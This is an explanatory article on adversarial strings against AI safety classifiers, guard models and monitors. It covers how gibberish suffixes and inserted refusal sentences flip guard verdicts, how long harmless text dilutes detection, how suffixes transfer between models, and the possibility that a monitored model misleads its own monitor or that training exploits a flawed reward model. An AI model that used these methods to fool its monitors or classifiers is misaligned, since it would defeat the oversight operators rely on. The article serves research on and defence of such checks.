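# Adversarial strings against AI safety classifiers and monitors

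## What safety classifiers, monitors and adversarial strings are

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to screen the main model's inputs and outputs, so that they can block a request for help with a weapon or an answer that provides it. A monitor scores the outputs or actions of another model, called the monitored model, while that model is in use. Classifiers and monitors are usually neural networks, and a systematic search can often find text that makes a neural network produce the wrong label or score. Such text is called an adversarial string, and it is frequently gibberish to a human reader.

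### From tokens to a verdict

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns a probability for every possible next token, $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. A chatbot produces an answer by using these probabilities to choose a token, adding it to the sequence and running the function again. In each run, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called its internal activations.

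Developers can also turn a language model into a classifier by training it to judge text. The result is called a guard model. *SEALGuard* (2025), a guard for Southeast Asian languages, reads a prompt and generates a reply whose first token, "safe" or "unsafe", is the verdict. That verdict leaves out the probabilities the model gave to each word, which *Granite Guardian* (2024) uses to calculate a risk score. This guard answers "Yes" (harmful) or "No". It adds up the probabilities of all the likely first tokens that contain "yes" in any spelling, does the same for "no", and scales the two sums to add up to one. If the sums are 0.6 and 0.2, the risk score is 0.75. Other guards don't use the probabilities of output words. The one described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) has a small extra layer that gives, at every token of a response, the probability that the response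 so far is unsafe.

A classifier turns its score into a decision by using a threshold, the score above which it flags the text. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses at a score of 0.43, and its developers keep a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more harm. In an invented example, a question about how to "kill the lights" in a lecture hall scores 0.40 because of the verb, and a roundabout request for help with getting into a neighbour's email account scores 0.38. At a threshold of 0.43 both messages pass, and the email request is a miss. At 0.35 the guard stops both, and the question about the lights is a false alarm. No threshold gets both messages right, because the harmless one has the higher score, so the guard would need to score them more accurately.

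Lenin and colleagues list "kill the lights" among the ordinary expressions that set off false alarms in guards. They also note that nurses ask about overdoses and security engineers ask how exploits work, so a guard with a very low threshold fails the people who most need an answer. Operators therefore tend to decide how many false alarms they can accept and set the threshold to match. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes the same approach with a limit of 1% false alarms on safe prompts, as well as a simpler one that treats a commercial service's score above 0.5 as unsafe.

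The rule can use more than one cutoff. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a response when one token scores at least 0.975, or when two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The higher cutoff is meant to catch very short harmful answers, and the lower one is for answers that gradually become harmful.

An attacker usually cannot change the threshold, but can change the text and, through it, the score. Sometimes very little text is enough to determine the score. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that the single word "unsafe", sent with no context, led many guard models to a confident verdict of "unsafe". That input took no search to find, whereas adversarial strings are found by searching, typically for text that moves the verdict from harmful to harmless.

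### Where a classifier can sit

The earliest check is an input classifier, which reads the user's request before the main model answers. It can stop a bad request using little compute, but it does not check the answer. A harmless question about pesticides can lead to a reply that, several paragraphs in, gives instructions for making a poison.

An output classifier reads the response instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which pairs an output classifier with a separate input classifier. The output classifier checks the response as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. It doesn't receive the user's question, so it can't distinguish "Here is the recipe" in reply to a question about bread from the same words in reply to a question about explosives.

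Exchange classifiers read a response together with the prompt that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues moved to this design after finding that attackers could get the main model to phrase harmful answers in terms that looked innocent on their own. HaloGuard 2.0 is also an exchange classifier because it takes in the prompt as context, although its developers call it an output guard. A classifier that reads both can learn to judge the prompt and largely ignore the response. Lenin and colleagues found this error in an early version of their guard, which got only 13.9% of pairs right when each pair held one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. An exchange classifier also reads the user's text when it judges the model's answer, so a user can give it an adversarial string directly. With an output-only classifier, the user has to get the main model to write the string.

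A monitor can also read the main model's activations instead of its text. An activation probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In symbols, this is $\sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$, where $\psi$ is the activations, $W$ the learned weights, $b$ a learned constant and $\sigma$ the function that converts the total into a probability. The main model already computes its activations, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

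Finally, a monitor can score actions. More and more models work as agents that run commands, edit files or send messages instead of only writing replies. The wording of a command may not show whether it is harmful, since deleting a folder can be routine or disastrous depending on which folder it is and who asked. Guards for chat text do not automatically cover actions. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, covers tool calls and actions only where they appear as text in a response.

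### Adversarial strings and their history

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a neural network err, and an adversarial string is one made of text. It differs from the better-known kind of jailbreak (an input that gets a chatbot past its safeguards), in which a user talks the model into playing a role or claims to be a researcher. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compares such jailbreaks to social engineering, the use of confidence tricks on people. The paper's own inputs come from optimisation, with no attempt to make them meaningful. A program tries changes to the tokens and keeps those that move the model's output towards the one the attacker wants. A string placed at the end of an otherwise ordinary input is called an adversarial suffix.

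A string is universal if it works on many different inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, put this as a minimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

Here $f$ is the model under attack, $t$ is an ordinary input from a collection $\mathcal{T}$, $t_{adv}$ is the string placed in front of it, and $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model is close to giving that label. An attack on a single input needs a small loss only on that input, whereas a universal string needs a small average loss over the whole collection. A universal string is harder to find, but anyone who obtains one can use it without knowing how to find another.

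Adversarial strings are easiest to find with white-box access, which means knowing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes to the input are likely to change the output most. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs. A string found on one model can also work on another, which is called transfer. This weakens the protection companies get from keeping their weights secret, because an attacker can search for a string on a freely available model and then try it on others.

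The first targets were simpler than chatbots. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts spam filters among the early ones. The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that changes a person would hardly notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. In one set of altered pictures, the network labelled every one an ostrich. Many altered pictures also misled networks that the researchers had trained separately, even on different data. Wallace and colleagues (2019) did something similar with text. When they put the same three words in front of film reviews, a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. Strings like these are easy to see because a token can't be changed slightly the way a picture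 can, so they are suited to systems whose input no person reads.

Chat models seemed more robust for a while. Carlini and colleagues found that the text attacks of the time mostly failed against Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training, but they warned that this was not good evidence of robustness, because the same attacks also failed in cases where the researchers knew that a working input existed. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues found suffixes that made Vicuna produce harmful behaviour on 99 of 100 test requests, and some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chat models whose weights the researchers had never seen. The older problem of small changes fooling image classifiers also remains. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies it, and Rando and colleagues describe even robustness to small, strictly bounded changes as largely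 unsolved.

### Which model the string fools, and who supplies it

The adversarial suffixes of 2023 made the chatbot itself comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. A safety classifier used alongside the chatbot is a separate target and may still flag the exchange, so an attacker who wants a harmful answer has to get past both models, perhaps with different text for each. The distinction also matters in research, because experimenters often use a language model to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Rando and colleagues note that a strong attack may fool this judge too and so be recorded as a failure.

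The source of the string also matters. The most obvious source is a malicious user. Carlini and colleagues add a malicious third party, who plants text in, say, an email that an honest user's assistant will later read. The monitored model could also be a source, since it writes much of what its monitor reads and would be well placed to mislead the monitor if it had reason to.

A control setup is meant to keep the use of a model safe even if the model's aims are bad. Its designers therefore take seriously the possibility that the model will try to interfere with its monitor.

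Something similar can happen during training, even if no person or model has bad aims. A reward model scores the outputs of the model being trained, and training reinforces whatever scores well. If some odd kind of text gets an undeserved high score, training will tend to find it and make the model produce more of it. An overseer is any model whose judgements are used to train or check another model, so the term covers both monitors and reward models.

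Researchers disagree about which of these cases is most worrying. Cunningham and colleagues build their defences against outsiders, especially people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a March 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the research organisation FAR.AI worries most about flaws in the "helper" models that train and check a main model, because a main model that exploits its helpers may end up with the wrong aims. FAR.AI thinks a main model with good aims is not necessarily dangerous, even if strangers can trick it.

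A commenter on the essay disagreed about reward models, arguing that if people keep rating fresh outputs, they will notice undeserved scores and correct them, so a fragile reward model requires extra human labour but does little other harm. One of the essay's authors replied that people may not be able to supply those ratings fast enough, and that a model once rewarded for bad behaviour might learn to hide it instead of dropping it. The commenter's argument is strongest when mistakes do little harm and there is always another round of training, and much weaker for a monitor that has to stop a single catastrophic action.

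## Why a meaningless string can change a model's verdict

A classifier's score usually combines a very large number of small contributions. A search that pushes most of them slightly in the same direction can therefore change the verdict, even though no single change matters much. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input's features.

### A linear classifier in numbers

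Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and the function $\sigma$ converts the weighted total into a probability of harm, as in an activation probe. A harmful input scores 3, which gives a probability of about 0.95. An attacker then lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all 1,000 together lower it by 5. The score is now −2 and the probability is about 0.12, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 lets the input pass.

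If the changes were the same size but in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, because about half would raise the score and half would lower it. The score would typically shift by about 0.16. The attacker's choice of directions shifts it about 30 times as far. That ratio is the square root of the number of features, so with 100,000 features it would be over 300.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the problem to many small changes adding up. If each of $n$ features moves by $\epsilon$ and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score can change by as much as $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no feature moves by more than $\epsilon$. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s got 1.6% of ordinary pictures wrong, but 99% of pictures in which every pixel had been shifted by a quarter of its range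 towards the wrong answer. Training neural networks on random noise did little to protect them. Two networks trained that way misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial pictures, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

A neural network isn't a weighted sum of its inputs, so an attacker also needs to calculate the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each input number changes slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the property that makes networks trainable also makes them easy to attack.

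Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks behave almost linearly around any given input, in which case the arithmetic above would apply directly. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the networks were less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear example still shows how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain what goes wrong in a deep network.

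### Why tokens are different

The example also assumes that a feature can take any value, which is nearly true of pixels but not of tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the attacker can only choose among the lists for tokens in the vocabulary, so they can't pick a point halfway between "cat" and "the". A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to these numbers. Replacing a token changes them by much more, so attackers can use the gradient only to choose which replacements to try.

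Judging from the linear case, this probably slows the search without removing the weakness. In a hypothetical classifier that adds up one weight per token, the vocabulary's most favourable token for the attacker might lower the score by 0.25. Twenty such tokens would lower it by 5, as in the earlier example, while the effects of twenty random tokens would mostly cancel out. The attacker's twenty tokens would probably be gibberish, since the search selects them only for their effect on the score.

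An attacker also has many strings to search through. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, and almost none of them occurred in any training set.

### Useful but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that small changes can reverse a classifier's verdict because some of the patterns it relies on are predictive but easy to alter. Training rewards accuracy, so a classifier learns any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns people don't notice. For example, a faint texture might be as good a sign of a dog as the shape of its ears, but much easier to change.

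Their definitions make this precise for a problem with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ assigns a number to each input $x$. It is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some $\rho$ above zero. It is *robustly* useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

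Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes and $\gamma$ is again positive. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones, because both kinds lower the average error.

To test the idea, the team used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a clear picture of a bird labelled "truck", for example. A new classifier trained only on this set got 63.3% of unaltered test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The alterations must therefore have contained something that also helps to recognise real trucks.

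The visible content of the pictures might still correlate slightly with the new labels, and Gabriel Goh found a small leak of this kind in a reply that Ilyas and colleagues cite. A stricter version of the experiment avoids this problem by giving all pictures in a class the same wrong label, so that a classifier relying on visible shapes would learn to give the wrong answer every time. Accuracy on the ordinary test pictures was 43.7%, lower than before but more than four times the rate for guessing.

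The team also rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant classifier uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with considerable resistance, so at least part of the weakness comes from the data. If fragile patterns are in the data, separately trained models are likely to learn some of the same ones, which would help explain why attacks transfer between models.

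This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit such features and from which a classifier can't learn anything that generalises. The features may also be partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a machine would give to adversarial pictures and did well above chance on most of them.

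Safety classifiers also have fragile features, and one paper traced them to the training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". Refusal wording therefore predicts the label very well in this dataset, but a response can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions. The researchers added refusal sentences to harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. They tested three such sentences at the start of responses on WildGuard-7B, a guard trained on this dataset. In 37.7% of cases, at least one of the three changed a correct verdict to "unharmful", compared with 0.7% for three control sentences. For two guards whose training data included a wider variety of safe replies, the rate was about 5%, close to their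 control rates.

A similar dependence can produce false alarms. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) compares 150 harmful prompts with 150 harmless ones that use the same sensitive vocabulary. A reasoning model with standard safety training defended against 98.7% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.7% of the harmless ones, which suggests that much of its success came from reacting to the sensitive words.

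These two studies used readable text with cues strong enough for researchers to name. An optimised string may work by combining many weaker cues that nobody has named, but this is a guess based on the picture experiments.

### Errors close to almost every input

Another explanation does not depend on what the features are. In a space with many dimensions, a classifier can be right almost everywhere and still have an error close to almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, "Adversarial Spheres". Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere the point is on.

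A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors, moving only along the sphere so that the correct answer never changed. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors in networks trained on versions of the task with fewer than 100 dimensions.

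The reason is that almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. Even if all the errors sit together in a cap around one pole, and the cap covers only 1% of the surface, its edge comes close to the equator and so to nearly everything else. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no arrangement of the errors does better than this. If $p$ is the classifier's accuracy and $n$ the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

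$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only raises it to about 0.21. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result: in high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is a short step from any region that is not too small.

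These errors are easier to see in a simpler network from the same study, whose boundary between the two classes is an ellipsoid with 500 axes. The classifier is perfect only if every axis ends between the two spheres. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet at least 325 of the axes had the wrong length (a figure caption gives 394). For a typical point, the errors along different axes cancel out, like the random moves in the linear example, but an attacker looks for a point where they don't cancel.

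The researchers also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. Its average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps because training improved the average case at the expense of the worst case. With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, the same network got every axis right. These errors are therefore avoidable even in 500 dimensions, but avoiding them can take far more data than achieving a good test score.

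Real data may not behave like the spheres. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than the geometry requires. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method for building a classifier that is nearly perfect on concentric spheres, even under attack and with a modest amount of training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone likely does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

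*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes a different geometric problem. Real data often occupy a thin surface within a much larger space. A classifier can be right on that surface and wrong just off it, and many directions lead off it. Gibberish seems to fit this account well, since readable text makes up a tiny part of all possible token sequences, though applying the account to text is an inference. It also can't explain every adversarial error, because the errors on the spheres lay on the surface of the data itself.

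Fragile features and geometry are compatible explanations, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles* attributes most adversarial examples to the two together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another possible cause, superposition, in which a network packs more features into its activations than it can keep separate. The most important lesson of the spheres for testing a monitor is that millions of ordinary exchanges without a mistake are weak evidence about how it will handle an input that someone has searched for.

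### What a suffix does inside a chat model

Experiments on attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, have traced the effect of adversarial suffixes more directly. In each layer, attention updates a token's activations with a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. After the suffix, software adds a few fixed tokens, called template tokens, to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The model starts its answer from the last of these tokens.

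In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used the search method from Zou et al. (2023) to generate 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, a small chat model. They optimised each suffix for a single harmful request, then tried it on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of them, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

To find how the suffixes worked, the team took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking attention to the template tokens made the model refuse almost every time, while blocking it to other groups did so only occasionally. The suffix must do more than make the model begin with a word of agreement, because when the researchers supplied that opening themselves, blocking attention to the template tokens still defeated most of the attacks for most suffixes.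 They also copied the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, and in most cases the model then complied. They call the mechanism shallow because so much of it depends on a few positions just before the answer.

The next step was to measure how much of the information at the last template token came from the suffix. Let $Y$ be the total update that attention makes to that token in one layer, and $Y_{\mathcal{T}}$ the part that comes from a group of tokens $\mathcal{T}$. The group's dominance score is

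$$\frac{\langle Y_{\mathcal{T}}, Y \rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

which is the share of the update that the group supplies, measured in the direction of the whole. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. In an invented case, a suffix might account for 0.85, the harmful request for 0.10 and everything else for 0.05. The optimised suffixes had scores more than 1.5 times those of other added text, including jailbreaks written by hand. The request's own share almost vanished. The information that would normally lead to a refusal was still in the prompt, but little of it reached the position where the answer begins.

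Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more. The rank correlation was moderate, reaching 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly), so dominance does not guarantee success. The pattern remained among attempts that the model had refused, so dominance isn't merely a by-product of success.

If this dominance helps cause the failure, reducing it should help prevent it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on the connections from the user's text to the template tokens, cutting the 1% that carried the most attention to a tenth of their strength. On a set of prompts that had succeeded about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two percentage points at most. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence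 for the defence, because the team had made these suffixes for the unprotected models. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports that the attention pattern also varies with the position of the string, so measurements from the later layers alone can miss a successful attack.

### How far this applies to a monitor

These experiments all concern models that answer or refuse, whereas a monitor gives a score. But a guard model that replies "safe" or "unsafe" is similar internally. Like them, it processes a text followed by template tokens and computes its verdict at the last position. This shared design suggests that a string that dominated that position could keep the harmful passage from affecting the verdict in the same way.

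A guard may be easier to attack than a chat model in one respect. The string only has to push a single number across the threshold once, whereas a chat model has to continue with a harmful answer for many tokens. Some of the suffixes in the study failed because the model agreed and then refused anyway. Other guard designs should be harder to attack. An exchange classifier may read a long response between the user's string and the verdict, and if a guard scores every token, as HaloGuard 2.0 does, the string has to keep many scores low.

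*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested whether several guard models could catch short harmful passages hidden in harmless text from Wikipedia. On average, the guards caught 76% of the passages in inputs of about 250 words but only 25% in inputs of about 32,000 words, though the most resilient guard still caught 69% at the greatest length. When copies of the harmful passage filled the same space instead, the average fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the drop came from dilution by harmless text rather than from length.

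They then looked inside six of the guards. Between the shortest and longest inputs, attention from the verdict position to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" scores shrank with it. Restricting the guards to the harmful passage raised the detection rate from 47.8% to 70.2%, while restricting them to an equal amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%. The researchers also found a small set of attention heads (units that each direct attention separately) that focused on harmful passages. Strengthening those heads' attention to the passage eightfold raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect.

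A guard's verdict therefore depends on how much attention the harmful passage receives, and other text can draw that attention away. Ben-Tov and colleagues observed the same sort of competition in chat models. But it took thousands of words of unoptimised Wikipedia text to do what a suffix does in a few tokens. It is still an inference that a short optimised string changes a guard's verdict in the same way.

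Feng and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence, because the refusal sentences in their experiments were short. They found a small set of attention heads and individual neurons that caused much of the effect, and suppressed them without retraining the guards. Across seven guards, the average rate at which the sentences overturned a correct verdict fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. The researchers had chosen these components using sentences at the start of a response, but suppressing them also helped when the sentences came later. So at least one short cue works through a limited part of a guard's network. But these sentences have a plain meaning, and a gibberish string could work through different or more widely spread components.

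Many activation probes read the position that suffixes dominate. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a detector that follows the last token of a prompt through all the layers of the main model. In each layer, it measures how closely the token's activations match a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In a Llama model, the match for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about the eighth layer and then rose steadily, while the match for harmless prompts showed no consistent rise. The detector classifies prompts by the shape of this curve. With a different main model, it scored 98.4 on a jailbreak benchmark, where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. The best guard model in the comparison scored 96.9.

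In Ben-Tov and colleagues' example from Gemma 2, the influence of the harmful request began to fade after the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after the fifteenth. The detector relies on signs of harm growing across roughly the same layers, though the layer numbers do not match exactly because the models differ. A strong suffix might therefore flatten the curve and make a harmful prompt look harmless. It might instead bend the curve into a shape that ordinary prompts never produce, which a detector could learn to flag. Running the detector on optimised suffixes would show which happens.

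## When a string found on one model works on another

An attacker needs access to a monitor's weights or verdicts to search for a string on it directly, and developers can withhold both. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls having neither "no-box" access, because even black-box access lets the attacker see outputs. A no-box attacker has to search on a different model and hope that the string transfers to the monitor.

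The danger of a given transfer rate depends on how many times the attacker can try. Suppose each string has a 2% chance of getting past a hidden monitor. Fifty independent tries would give a 64% chance of at least one success. But if the developer closes the attacker's account after one flagged message, or shuts down a monitored model after one flagged action, the attacker gets only one try, with a 2% chance of success.

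Almost all the measurements come from chat models, so they apply to monitors only by analogy.

### The 2023 claim and its revision

Zou and colleagues found suffixes on open chat models and tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. A single suffix, found on four open models at once, made GPT-3.5 comply with 47.4% of the requests, GPT-4 with 29.1% and Claude 2 with 1.8%. With no suffix, the rates were 1.8%, 8.0% and zero. Counting a request as successful if at least one of several suffixes worked raised the rates to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. The extra tries helped a lot against GPT-3.5 but barely helped against Claude 2, so assuming that tries succeed independently probably overestimates the attacker's success against a resistant target.

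Two of the four source models were versions of Vicuna, which its developers had trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain the higher rates on the GPT models.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the search with the same combinations of source models and tested the strings on 13 open models. It subtracted each model's rate of harmful answers without a string, to exclude those the model would have given anyway. The strings transferred inconsistently. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β.

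Those last three models had gone through preference optimisation, which favours the answers that people or a scoring model prefer. Other models had only learned to imitate example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. These imitation-trained models often refused plainly harmful requests, but strings overcame their refusals much more easily.

Searching directly on preference-optimised models didn't help much either. Strings found on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on the larger Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Three strings found on the larger model itself raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

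Yet Zou and colleagues had found a suffix on Llama2-7B-Chat that worked on 84% of requests it had not been optimised for. The two studies used different requests and counted success differently, but luck also seems to matter. When Meade and colleagues searched on both Llama 2 models together, two of their three strings produced no harmful answers from either. They claim only that this search does not reliably find transferable strings for such models, not that none can exist. An attacker who sees the target's outputs can repeat the search and keep the best string. An attacker with no-box access can't tell which string is best, so they should expect a result closer to the average.

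### What predicts transfer

One candidate is the effect of a suffix on the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four chat models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. For each combination they calculated the suffix push:

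$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle a^{\text{base}}, v \rangle - \langle a^{\text{suffix}}, v \rangle$$

Here $v$ is the refusal direction, $a^{\text{base}}$ is the activations at the end of the request alone, and $a^{\text{suffix}}$ is the activations with the suffix attached. If the request alone scores 8 along the refusal direction and the suffix lowers the score to 3, the push is 5.

A larger push was associated with more success in all four models. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2, 13 in Qwen 2.5, 18 in Vicuna and 35 in Llama 2. When the researchers combined several predictors, the push remained the strongest in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own position along the refusal direction was a stronger predictor. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

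Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues tested only one pair of different models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's worked on Llama 3.2. The push again predicted success on Qwen, but there were too few successes on Llama 3.2 to tell whether it did there too.

The developer of a hidden monitor can calculate how far a string pushes the monitor's internal activations, which an attacker can't do. A guard model may well have a similar direction that separates harmful text from harmless text, though Ball and colleagues studied only chat models.

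Transfer may also depend on how alike two models are internally. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the study found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, then measured how alike two models were by how much their lists overlapped. The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. This link was also strong for some dissimilar pairs, but it was never weak for very similar ones. The study tested 33 kinds of jailbreak, many of them readable, so the result may not hold for optimised suffixes.

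Angell and colleagues also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, using three pairs of models from different families. The paired models became more similar, and transfer increased. This fits Zou and colleagues' guess about Vicuna and ChatGPT, and suggests that models can come to share weaknesses through training on harmless data.

The results for optimised suffixes are less consistent. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) made suffixes on 20 chat models and tested them on the others. The table shows some of their results as the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded. NeuralChat, Zephyr and Hermes-2 derive from Mistral, and Vicuna derives from Llama.

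| Suffixes from | NeuralChat | Zephyr | Hermes-2 | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 72 | 56 | 12 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-2 | 72 | 67 | 14 | 8 | 23 | 1 |
| Vicuna | 82 | 53 | 19 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen | 69 | 67 | 8 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

Whether a suffix works depends far more on the target model than on the model it was found on. Almost any suffix worked on NeuralChat, and almost none worked on Llama-3. Suffixes found on Llama-2 did much better on Zephyr, an unrelated model, than on Vicuna, which is related to Llama-2. Unlike Meade and colleagues' figures, these success rates include any harmful answers the model would have given without a suffix, so NeuralChat's high rates may partly reflect a general tendency to answer harmful requests.

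Within a family, more similar models showed more transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91 excluding Hermes-2 and 0.78 including it. Between families the correlation was −0.34, likely because differences in the targets' resistance outweigh the effect of similarity. On one measure, Vicuna is 77% similar to Qwen and only 10% similar to NeuralChat, yet its suffixes worked on 2% of requests to Qwen and 82% of requests to NeuralChat.

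Wertheizer and colleagues built a defence on the idea that shared internal structure causes transfer. They trained a small set of added weights to make a model's activations on harmful prompts differ from those of a second model. They also designed the training to encourage refusals and preserve harmless answers. On Mistral, the most vulnerable of the five models they defended, the success rate of suffixes from the 20 sources fell from about 36% to 1.1%.

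This is weaker evidence for the idea than it looks, because transfer to Mistral still fell to zero when the researchers removed the part of the training that pushes activations away from the anchor. Without that part, refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 for the full method, so the push away from the anchor may do more to limit false refusals than to block suffixes. The defence also gave much less protection against suffixes found by searching on the defended models themselves, which succeeded on 40% of requests to Mistral and 54% to Vicuna.

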